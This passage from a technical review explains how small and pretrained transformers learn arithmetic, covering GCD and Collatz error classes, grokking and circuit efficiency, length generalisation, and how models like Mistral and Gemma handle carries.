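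The model behaves this way because it can't tell the members of a group apart. With natural training data, 1 is by far the most common GCD in its group, so it is the best guess. When all GCDs are equally common in the training data, no member is a better guess than the others.

In base 1000, the rules eventually broke down completely. At epoch 400, the model gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. By epoch 740 it had learned 95 of the 100 GCDs, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3. These are the most common GCDs, so it could have scored no more than about 60% on random pairs. An earlier base-1000 model that had learned only 14 GCDs scored 84.7%.

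### Collatz steps by class

A GCD model can get a whole group right by giving a single answer. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Ashvni Narayanan studied a task where this is impossible, because the answer takes millions of different values. They combine each odd step of the Collatz sequence with the halving that always follows it, so an odd number *n* becomes (3*n* + 1)/2. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number and consists of two loops:

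1. Apply (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even. This takes *k* rounds.
2. Halve until the result is odd. This takes *k*′ rounds.

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, so *k* = 3. The second loop halves 26 once to give 13, so *k*′ = 1. The result of the long step is written κ(*n*), so κ(7) = 13. The general formula is

κ(*n*) = ((3/2)<sup>*k*</sup>(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2<sup>*k*′</sup>.

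Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. The training data contained only *n* and κ(*n*), not the numbers in between. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy, while the base-11 model reached 37% and the base-3 model 25%. Most of the other odd-base models reached about 55%, 71% or 82%.

To find out why the scores bunched together, they sorted the test numbers by their remainder when divided by a power of two, 2<sup>*p*</sup>, which is the same as sorting by the last *p* binary digits, whatever base the model uses. With a large enough *p*, each model was right on more than 95% of the numbers in some groups and less than 1% in all the others. The base-11 model, for example, was almost always right on numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16.

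These classes account for its score. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 16 are the same numbers that leave 1 when divided by 8, so they make up 1/8 of all whole numbers. Those that leave 11 when divided by 16 make up another 1/16. The test used only odd numbers, which doubles these shares, so the expected accuracy is 2(1/8 + 1/16) = 37.5%, and the model scored 37.3%.

The last binary digits matter because they determine the lengths of both loops. The number of 1s at the end of *n* is *k*. For example, 7 is 111 in binary and needs three rounds of the first loop. Charton and Narayanan proved that the final digits also determine *k*′, though in a more complicated way. Each class that a model masters therefore corresponds to one pair of loop lengths:

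| Binary ending | *k* | *k*′ | Example | Share of odd numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | κ(9) = 7 | 25% | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | κ(11) = 13 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | κ(13) = 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | κ(7) = 13 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

The base-3 model learned only the first row and the base-11 model the first two. Eight models learned all four and scored about 55%.

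Models with different bases also succeeded and failed on almost all the same numbers. The base-15 and base-17 models each scored about 82%. On the same 100,000 test numbers, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955, so they agreed on 98%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 70%. The two models represent the same number with different digits, so the shared pattern must come from the task.

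### Stopping a loop too soon

The correct answer to a long Collatz step is always odd, but 25% of the base-27 model's answers were even. These even answers made up 88% of its errors. If its errors had been odd or even at random, only about half would have been even.

Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the correct one. In about 70% of the odd-base models' errors, the result was 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two. In these cases, the model had done the first loop correctly but stopped halving too soon. The base-11 model had learned to halve only once. On 13, this rule gives 20 after the first loop and then 10, when the correct answer is 5. The base-27 model had learned up to three halvings after a single round of the first loop. On 21, its rule gives 32, 16, 8 and then 4, when the correct answer is 1. The model followed this pattern on 99% of the inputs that needed more halvings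 than it had learned.

Models for even bases make a less obvious version of this error. Their training answers always end in an odd digit, and so do nearly all their predictions. A model that stops halving too soon therefore usually gives an odd number close to two or four times the correct answer. In base 26, the prediction usually differed from that multiple by 1, 13 or 169.

If the first loop is too long for the model, it usually runs the longest one it has learned and then halves once. Between 80% and 95% of the errors on these inputs follow this rule, depending on the base. These answers can only be approximate. For example, if a model has learned at most two rounds of the first loop and the input is 7, it reaches 17, and half of 17 is not a whole number.

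Charton and Narayanan describe more than 90% of all failures as correct calculations with the wrong loop lengths. This description is literally true when the model's answer is an exact multiple of the correct one, and approximate for the rest of these failures. They conclude that the arithmetic is easy for the models to learn, but the number of times to repeat it is hard.

The best models' rare errors look different. The base-24 model got 243 of 100,000 questions wrong, mainly ones with very long first loops. In one case, it had to write the digits 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1. It wrote 8, 8 in place of 3, 20 and got the other eight digits right. The answer was wrong by less than one part in eight million, so the model can't have used the wrong number of halvings.

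More balanced training data, which had helped with GCDs, did not help here. When Charton and Narayanan gave longer first loops a larger share of the training set, accuracy in most odd bases fell to zero or near zero.

Models don't always learn arithmetic one class at a time. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) compares an addition model's answers with the correct totals during training, finds that the errors gradually shrink, and describes the model as an increasingly refined approximation. A Collatz model instead goes from almost always wrong to almost always right on one class while still failing on the next.

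### Numbers longer than the training examples

Charton found his rules by looking for patterns in the answers. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead started with a theory of what a model should learn and used it to predict the wrong answers.

Their theory concerns transformers with absolute position embeddings, which label each token with its place in the sequence. Suppose such a model trains on sums in which the longer number has *n* digits. Any places further to the left contain only zeros, so the model never learns to use digits there. Xu and colleagues predict that on longer numbers it will calculate

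(*a* mod 10<sup>*n*</sup>) + (*b* mod 10<sup>*n*</sup>),

where "mod" means the remainder after division. In other words, it will keep the last *n* digits of each number, ignore the rest and add correctly. For a model trained on four digits, the predicted answer to 91234 + 15678 is 1234 + 5678 = 6912. The correct answer is 106912.

The researchers tested this on six-layer models that write the units digit first. A model trained on four-digit sums correctly answered all sums of up to four digits but none with five to nine digits. On the longer sums, its answers matched the prediction 100% of the time, in tests with 10,000 random sums of each length. Models trained on five, six and seven digits gave the same result.

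The carry flag that Shintani found is what this rule predicts for a model trained on two-digit sums.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. The proof relies on a theorem that transformers can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs. A transformer could therefore learn the predicted function, but many other functions fit the training sums equally well and treat the extra digits differently. Xu and colleagues assume that training has fully converged, but the theorem does not determine which of these functions training will produce.

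Xu and colleagues also applied the theory to modular addition, in which the model gives the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A model that ignores the leading digits still gives the correct remainder when the part it ignores is a multiple of the modulus. With a modulus of 100 this always happens, because only the last two digits affect the remainder. With 150, it happens when the leading parts of the two numbers add up to a multiple of 3, which is true about a third of the time. With 101 or 201 it is rare, and it is impossible if the leading parts are too small to add up to a multiple of the modulus.

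The table gives the measured accuracy of models trained on numbers of up to four digits:

| Modulus | Predicted accuracy | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 8 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0 at 5 digits, then 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.0% | 33.7% |
| 201 | 0 at 5 and 6 digits, then 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

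The model also ignores the extra digits when the modulus is 150, although the scores alone could suggest that it had partly learned to handle longer numbers. The theory does not match the model's answers perfectly for every modulus. For 201, it correctly predicted between 90% and 97% of the answers on longer numbers.

Some transformers use relative position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute places. Xu and colleagues argue that these models can add longer numbers than they trained on, because every column works the same way. But the theory predicts that they will fail when a carry depends on digits further away than any in training. A model trained on five-digit sums, for example, should fail when a carry has to pass through at least four columns that each sum to 9.

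Xu and colleagues did not test this prediction. They cite experiments by other groups in which such models added longer numbers successfully. But they estimate that the failure affects fewer than one in 10,000 cases for a model trained on five digits, and far fewer for models trained on more digits, so random sums would rarely reveal it.

### What the answers leave open

A proposed rule can match a model's accuracy without giving the same answers. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square greater than 1. For example, 10 is squarefree, but 12 is not because it is divisible by 4. The models' only input was each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes. They reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree".

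To find out how, Lowry-Duda trained another model with only the remainders for 2 and 3, and it scored 70.1%. The explanation is that about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones are, so answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right about 70.3% of the time.

That is very close to the full model's score, but the full model gives different answers. The same probabilities imply that the odd-or-even rule would recognise about 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others. The full model recognised 78% and 59%, so it must use more than the remainder on division by 2. Lowry-Duda's explanation is that it uses divisibility by many small primes. He did not test this explanation against individual answers, as Charton did for GCDs.

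The choice of test questions can also suggest the wrong rule. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a model to find the remainder when *a*<sup>*b*</sup> is divided by *c*. Partway through training, it answered 19 to all 10,012 test questions whose correct answer was 91. The sample contained only 512 different questions, which made 19 look just like one of Charton's fixed wrong answers. When they removed the duplicates and tested many more questions, the model still answered 19 to common inputs, but it answered 1 to rarer ones, and 1 was the most common answer overall.

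Even a rule that predicts every answer doesn't show which parts of the network carry it out. Charton found the GCD pattern in transformers of very different sizes and saw similar results in LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of network without the transformer's attention layers, so these networks can't all use the same components. Transformers trained on modular addition can also reach the right answers in different ways. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), earlier work found two algorithms for this task, known as Clock and Pizza.

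The Collatz models are harder to explain. An odd-base model behaves as if it had access to the last few binary digits of its input, but in an odd base those depend on every digit of the number. Charton and Narayanan tested whether transformers could learn to convert numbers from one base to another. Only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, and all 8 converted from base 4 or base 12 to a closely related base. They also tested whether models could predict just the two loop lengths, without calculating κ(*n*). The odd-base models output 1 and 1 every time and never exceeded 25% accuracy. Odd-base models' answers show that they sort inputs by their binary endings, but how they do so remains unknown.

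Finding out would require experiments on the network itself. Africa and colleagues ran some on their own model, using activation patching on questions where *a*<sup>*b*</sup> is smaller than *c*, so the answer is *a*<sup>*b*</sup> itself. They report that a circuit made up of the final layer's attention heads was as accurate as the full model on these questions. They did not trace what makes the model answer 19 instead of 91.

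## How training leaves a skill partly learned

Researchers know much more about modular addition than about modular exponentiation. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. A small transformer can learn to do this perfectly, but for much of its training it gets almost every unseen question wrong. Researchers have worked out much of what changes inside it during that time.

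In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the delay, known as grokking, between fitting the training data and generalising. They found that held-out accuracy could rise from chance to perfect, and that networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalise.

### A circuit that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The model began to answer the other pairs correctly after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The researchers then worked out its method from its weights.

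The method resembles adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Each number becomes an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and a full turn takes off 113 automatically. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network works in three steps:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
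3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

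Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When they removed the corresponding part of the MLP layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how neurons combine in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron uses one frequency and gives a noisy score, but the neurons have different offsets, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds the scores. In an idealised version of the circuit, the remaining noise raises the scores of two wrong answers, the doubles of the two inputs. For 3 + 9, these are 6 and 18. Each scores about half as much as the correct answer, so the idealised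 circuit is still always right.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they looked for it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did without the five frequencies, and how well it did with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it came to depend on them more and more, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. That loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. For a long time, then, the network contained much of a correct circuit but still did poorly on unseen pairs. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

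### Why the correct circuit wins late

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat the delay as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes the rule. Their argument depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training programs add to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²,

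where α sets the strength of the penalty. The argument goes as follows:

1. A network that already gets every training question right can still reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident. This requires larger scores, and so larger weights.
2. Weight decay makes larger weights costly, so training settles where the gain in confidence no longer pays for the extra weight.
3. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. The more efficient circuit gets more confidence for the same cost, and ends up stronger.
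4. A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A circuit that computes the rule does not have to change.
5. At some size of training set, the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. Above it the rule should win, and below it memorisation should win.
6. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, so it memorises first even when the rule will win in the end.

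To check the fourth step, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the angle method did not. The researchers also built a simple simulation of the competition, in which the late improvement disappeared if the two circuits were equally quick to learn or if the correct one was less efficient.

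The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule will lose the correct circuit and go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued with between 390 and 1,494 of them. On the smallest sets, held-out accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. This happened at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this too, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient.

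This result is stranger than ordinary forgetting because these networks received no new examples. The 11-digit Quirke model, by contrast, lost its addition circuit after it had started training on a new task.

Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with some of each. Its held-out accuracy would then rise late, as in grokking, but stop partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Training could also settle on one circuit or the other, so the theory does not guarantee semi-grokking.

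They looked for it by training ten networks with different random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended at middling accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed there for a while. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, remained there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The final accuracy in some of the six runs may therefore reflect when the researchers stopped training.

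*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reproduces semi-grokking in different models. In one of them, semi-grokking occurred with 2,000 to 3,000 training examples, and the critical size was about 3,000.

### How firm the critical size is

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) puts the critical dataset size for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of all pairs, but this is probably a limit on what a network can learn in the 15,000 to 30,000 epochs its experiments lasted. The paper describes generalisation below 25% as impossible, yet the network that reached 100% after 18 million epochs had trained on only 12% of the pairs. The time needed rises extremely fast as the training set shrinks.

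Accuracy also depends on the network's earlier training. Some ungrokking runs settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed around 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

The random seed also affects when a network generalises. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), ten networks learned addition modulo 10. All of them generalised, but the sudden rise came anywhere from about epoch 320 to 760.

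A more serious problem for the theory is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training may favour efficient circuits in some other way. The theory also does not cover a result reported in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where networks trained without weight decay for about 10 million steps learned to generalise and later lost the ability, although their training set had not changed.

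The theory explains a good deal about networks trained with weight decay, but it doesn't explain every case in which a network gains or loses a general rule. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the researchers predicted it before observing it.

### What middling accuracy means

A network that gets 83% of unseen pairs right could have a circuit that works on 83% of them. It could also have a circuit that works on every pair, plus a memorising circuit that sometimes overrides it. For an unseen pair, the memorising circuit may give a high score to an arbitrary wrong number, and the network will be wrong whenever that score is higher than the correct circuit's score for the right answer.

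Varma and colleagues favour the view that these networks mix a correct circuit with a memorising one. They split each network's scores into a part that follows the angle method and a remainder, which they treated as memorisation. Across networks trained on progressively more data, the ratio of the first part to the second rose smoothly, by a factor of more than a million, as it would if the mixture were shifting towards the angle method. However, they warn that the measurement is flawed because it tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's contribution to the correct circuit.

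*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a network can contain the right structure and still fail. The researchers trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks scored 0.40%. They then built idealised networks using the angles they read from the trained weights, and these scored 95.8%. Rebuilding removed the noise that the original networks had to work with, so the experiment shows that they contained the right structure, but not that they could have used it.

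Middling accuracy can also come from memorisation alone. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network trained on 75% of the number pairs for addition modulo 23. Early in training, it got about 70% of the unseen pairs right, but only those it had seen in the opposite order. The network adds its representations of the two numbers before doing anything else, so it can't tell 3 + 9 from 9 + 3. About 72% of the unseen pairs should have had their reversed version in the training set, which accounts for the whole score.

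Reversed pairs can't explain the 83% accuracy in the semi-grokking example. The networks there trained on at most 16% of the pairs, so memorising both orders would have given them no more than about 16% accuracy on the rest. A mixture is more likely, but the overall accuracy doesn't establish it. The pairs the network gets wrong would be better evidence. If they formed a class that could be described from the numbers alone, the circuit itself would probably be incomplete, but if they depended on which examples were in the training set, memorised answers would be the more likely cause.

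### Carries and the amount of data

Modular addition on single tokens has no carries, so it can't show whether a network trained on too little data fails on long carries in particular. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) studied a task with carries, computing one step of the Collatz sequence (*n*/2 for even *n*, 3*n* + 1 for odd *n*). The models read numbers up to 200,000 in one of six bases and wrote the result in the same base.

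In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Models trained on enough different numbers generalised at about the same time. For models trained on fewer, held-out accuracy rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or never reached 90%. The amount of data needed depended heavily on the base, apparently because of how carries behave.

To calculate 3*n* + 1 by hand, start with a carry of 1 and work from the right. If the digit is *d*, the incoming carry is *c* and the base is *b*, write down the last digit of 3*d* + *c* in that base and carry ⌊(3*d* + *c*)/*b*⌋, which means the whole number of times *b* goes into 3*d* + *c*. The table shows the outgoing carry when the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2:

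| Digit | Base 6 | Base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | **0, 0, 1** |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | **1, 2, 2** |
| 6 | – | 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 | – | 2, 2, 2 |

In base 6, a digit's outgoing carry never depends on its incoming carry. In base 8, it does for the digits 2 and 5, which makes them carry-sensitive. They act like a column sum of 9 in ordinary addition, and a run of them can pass a change in the last digit to the front of the number.

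For example, 169 and 173 differ only in their last digit in both bases. In base 6 they are 441 and 445, and the results are 2204 and 2224, which differ in one digit. In base 8 they are 251 and 255, and the results are 774 and 1010.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarises this with a carry measure, η₁. Let *P*<sub>c</sub>(*j*) be the share of digits that send a carry of *j* when they receive a carry of *c*. Then

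η₁(*b*) = the largest value, over all pairs of incoming carries *c* and *c*′, of ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> |*P*<sub>c</sub>(*j*) − *P*<sub>c′</sub>(*j*)|.

In base 6, each outgoing carry comes from a third of the digits whatever the incoming carry, so all the differences are zero and η₁ = 0. In base 8, the number of digits that produce outgoing carries of 0, 1 and 2 depends on the incoming carry. The counts are 3, 3 and 2 for an incoming carry of 0; 3, 2 and 3 for an incoming carry of 1; and 2, 3 and 3 for an incoming carry of 2. Any two of these lists differ by 1 in two places, so η₁ = ½(1/8 + 1/8) = 1/8.

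Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured how many different training numbers a model needed to reach 90% held-out accuracy within 30,000 steps, using two seeds for each base:

| Base | η₁ | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Training numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
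| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Three comparisons favoured carries over the obvious alternative explanation, that shorter numbers are easier to learn. Gomezjurado Gonzalez chose them before training to separate the two explanations: base 6 against base 8, base 6 against base 16, and base 12 against base 16. In all three, the difference between bases was much larger than the difference between seeds. Base 6 needed about one-fifteenth as much data as base 8, although its numbers are longer.

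A second planned experiment replaced 3*n* + 1 with 5*n* + 1, which makes the carry measure zero for bases divisible by 5 instead of 3. Base 10 needed fewer than 500 training numbers, while base 6 now needed about 10,000. This rules out base 6 simply being easier for transformers. But the measure doesn't explain why, with 3*n* + 1, base 6 needs so much less data than bases 12 and 24, since it is zero for all three.

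The errors also depended on carries. Just below the threshold, models for bases 2, 8 and 16 were almost perfect on even numbers, where carries do not propagate, and much worse on odd ones. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between bases. Still, it suggests that these models had learned to handle short carries before long ones, which we would not expect if training were simply a competition between memorising and computing the rule.

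With enough training data, the failure on long carries disappeared and every base reached full accuracy. On the long Collatz step, however, some bases stayed inaccurate after hundreds of millions of examples.

A further experiment shows that a network can learn something useful from a small training set long before its answers improve. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the encoder (the half of the network that reads the input) from a base-8 model that had trained on 1,000 numbers for 500,000 steps, and trained a new decoder (the half that writes the answer) on top of it with 1,000 numbers. The result was 96% accurate. The same procedure reached 27% with an untrained encoder, and training a whole new model reached about 37%. Later versions of the encoder were more useful than earlier ones. With 50,000 training numbers, the untrained encoder worked just as well, so the long training had made up for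 a shortage of data.

### Digits learned from the top down

Within a single task, models also learn some parts of the answer before others. *Shattered Compositionality* trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and recorded the error rate for each digit. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, which is the reverse of the order people use. Because the models learned the larger place values first, their answers were close to the correct total before they were exactly right.

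The models learned the digits in the same order when they wrote the units digit first. This format slowed learning in these experiments, although it should make carrying easier. Larger models, and a pretrained language model with a billion weights, also learned from the highest digit down.

The paper's explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the hundreds digit of one input is 9, the total is likely to be large, so knowing that digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. No single input digit helps predict the other answer digits, because the other three numbers are random and make every value of those digits equally likely.

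This changes once the carry out of a column is known. Suppose two numbers are being added and one of the digits in a column is 7. The answer digit could be anything from 0 to 9, but if the column produces no carry, it must be 7, 8 or 9. In the four-number sums, the thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so once a model has learned the thousands digit, it can start to find patterns in the hundreds digit. Learning the hundreds digit then helps it learn the carry out of the tens column, and so on down to the units.

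The researchers tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of steps, the error rate on most of the lower digits stayed near 90%, the same as guessing. The random digits might have disrupted training in some other way, so the researchers also trained on correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rate on the three lower digits again stayed near 90%.

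This is good evidence that these models need the higher digits to learn the lower ones, but it is not a general law of arithmetic. The units digit of the answer depends only on the four units digits of the input, so a model could in principle learn it first. When the same researchers trained models to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned from both ends at once and learned the units digit early. The researchers based their explanation on the models' outputs and did not identify the circuits involved.

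Learning several parts of a skill at once can cause them to interfere with each other. A model trained to decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger first learned to compare the thousands digits. It then got worse at this for a while as it learned to answer "=" for identical numbers. It sometimes treated the matching last three digits in pairs such as 5293 and 6293 as a sign that the numbers were equal.

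In sorting, the interference lasted until the end of training. The models had to put four numbers in order and sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the question. For example, given 6589 and 6682, a model might write 6582 and 6689, swapping their last digits. The researchers call these mixing errors.

They tested whether conflicting digits made such errors more common. In 6589 and 6682, the digits conflict because the first number has the smaller hundreds digit but the larger units digit. In 6582 and 6689, the first number has the smaller digit in both places. The rate of mixing errors was 6.63% on the conflicting questions and 3.61% on the others, averaged over the last ten saved versions of the model. The difference is several times the variation between those versions. The models picked their digits partly at random, which probably added some errors, but this applied equally to both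 groups.

A mixing error shows that the model does not handle each number as a unit. Ordinary sorting compares and copies whole numbers, so it could put them in the wrong order but could never create a new number. The model seems to select each digit partly independently, which works as long as the selections agree.

### One circuit used for two kinds of question

Other networks do combine their skills. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where a letter could replace either number. For example, the model might be given *b* = 17 and have to calculate *b* + 19. During training, they left out about 30% of the number pairs in every form and never put certain letters in one of the two positions.

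The model correctly answered 99.4% of questions with the missing pairs and 99.6% of those with letters in new positions. It did this by using the same addition circuit for both kinds of question. Attention heads look up the number that each letter stands for and pass it to the MLP layer, which receives almost the same input as if the question had contained the number itself. When the researchers gave pairs of numbers directly to the addition circuit, it got 99.94% right, or all but about two of the 3,481 possible pairs.

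The model learned to add during the first 5,000 steps and to look up letters shortly afterwards. Until about step 14,500, however, it failed completely on questions with two letters when the second was *b*, a case missing from the training set. The addition circuit was already working, but the attention heads gave *b* less weight than other letters and so did not fetch its value. Accuracy on these questions rose by step 16,000 as the attention improved.

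Exoo and colleagues analysed one run in detail, but a second run had a similar problem with a different letter, *k*, in the first position. Both runs used the same kind of training data, so the random starting weights must have helped determine which case failed.

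## Why pretrained language models lose carries

Unlike the small models discussed so far, which learned little besides arithmetic, a pretrained language model learns to predict all kinds of text and picks up arithmetic from the sums in that text. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication in a suitable format and built an explicit internal representation of the incoming carry, with the carry values arranged around a ring. Studies of large pretrained models mostly find cruder methods, which the paper attributes to training data that never required the models to handle carries systematically.

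There are three main explanations for why pretrained models lose carries. The first is that they look only one column ahead. The second is that some of their attention heads deliver direct carries well but longer ones badly. The third is that they estimate the carry as a decimal number and sometimes round it the wrong way. All three predict errors next to columns that sum to 9, so telling them apart takes some work.

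### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on sums of between 2 and 11 three-digit numbers. They propose that a model estimates the carry into a column from the column sum immediately to its right, and ignores everything further right. If that column sum is *t*, the estimated carry is either

⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*<sub>max</sub>)/10⌋,

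where *c*<sub>max</sub> is the largest carry that could reach that column (1 when adding two numbers, 3 when adding four). If the two values are the same, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model picks one at random.

| Question | Tens column sum | Possible carry into the hundreds | Hundreds digit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 440 |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 | 402 |
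| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 | 28 | 2 or 3 | 8 or 9 | 901 |

When adding two numbers, only a column sum of 9 leaves the carry ambiguous, but with four numbers, any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 does. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time for two numbers and 87.8% for four, but this treats every column sum as equally likely. If the digits are random, the figures are 95% and 85%. Measured accuracy on the first digit roughly followed the predicted decline as the number of addends increased, but was lower than predicted for eight or more.

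In Mistral and the Gemma models, probes trained on the internal states just before the hundreds digit of a two-number sum could read the hundreds digit of the answer accurately and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The clearest evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, which separate the ways a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table shows how often each model got that digit right:

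| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Direct carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models fail on the cases where the rule predicts failure, but less often than it predicts. A model that used no information from the units column could not distinguish the last two types. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would get 70% of one type right and 30% of the other, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148%, Gemma-2-2B's to 143% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%, so all three models must use some information from the units column.

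Gemma-2-9B's overall score is also higher than looking one column ahead would allow. It got the first digit of random two-number sums right 98.8% of the time, while the best possible strategy that looks only one column ahead would get 95.5%. That strategy assumes no carry whenever the tens sum to 9, which is right in 55% of those cases. So the one-column limit describes where these models become unreliable, but they can use some information from beyond that column.

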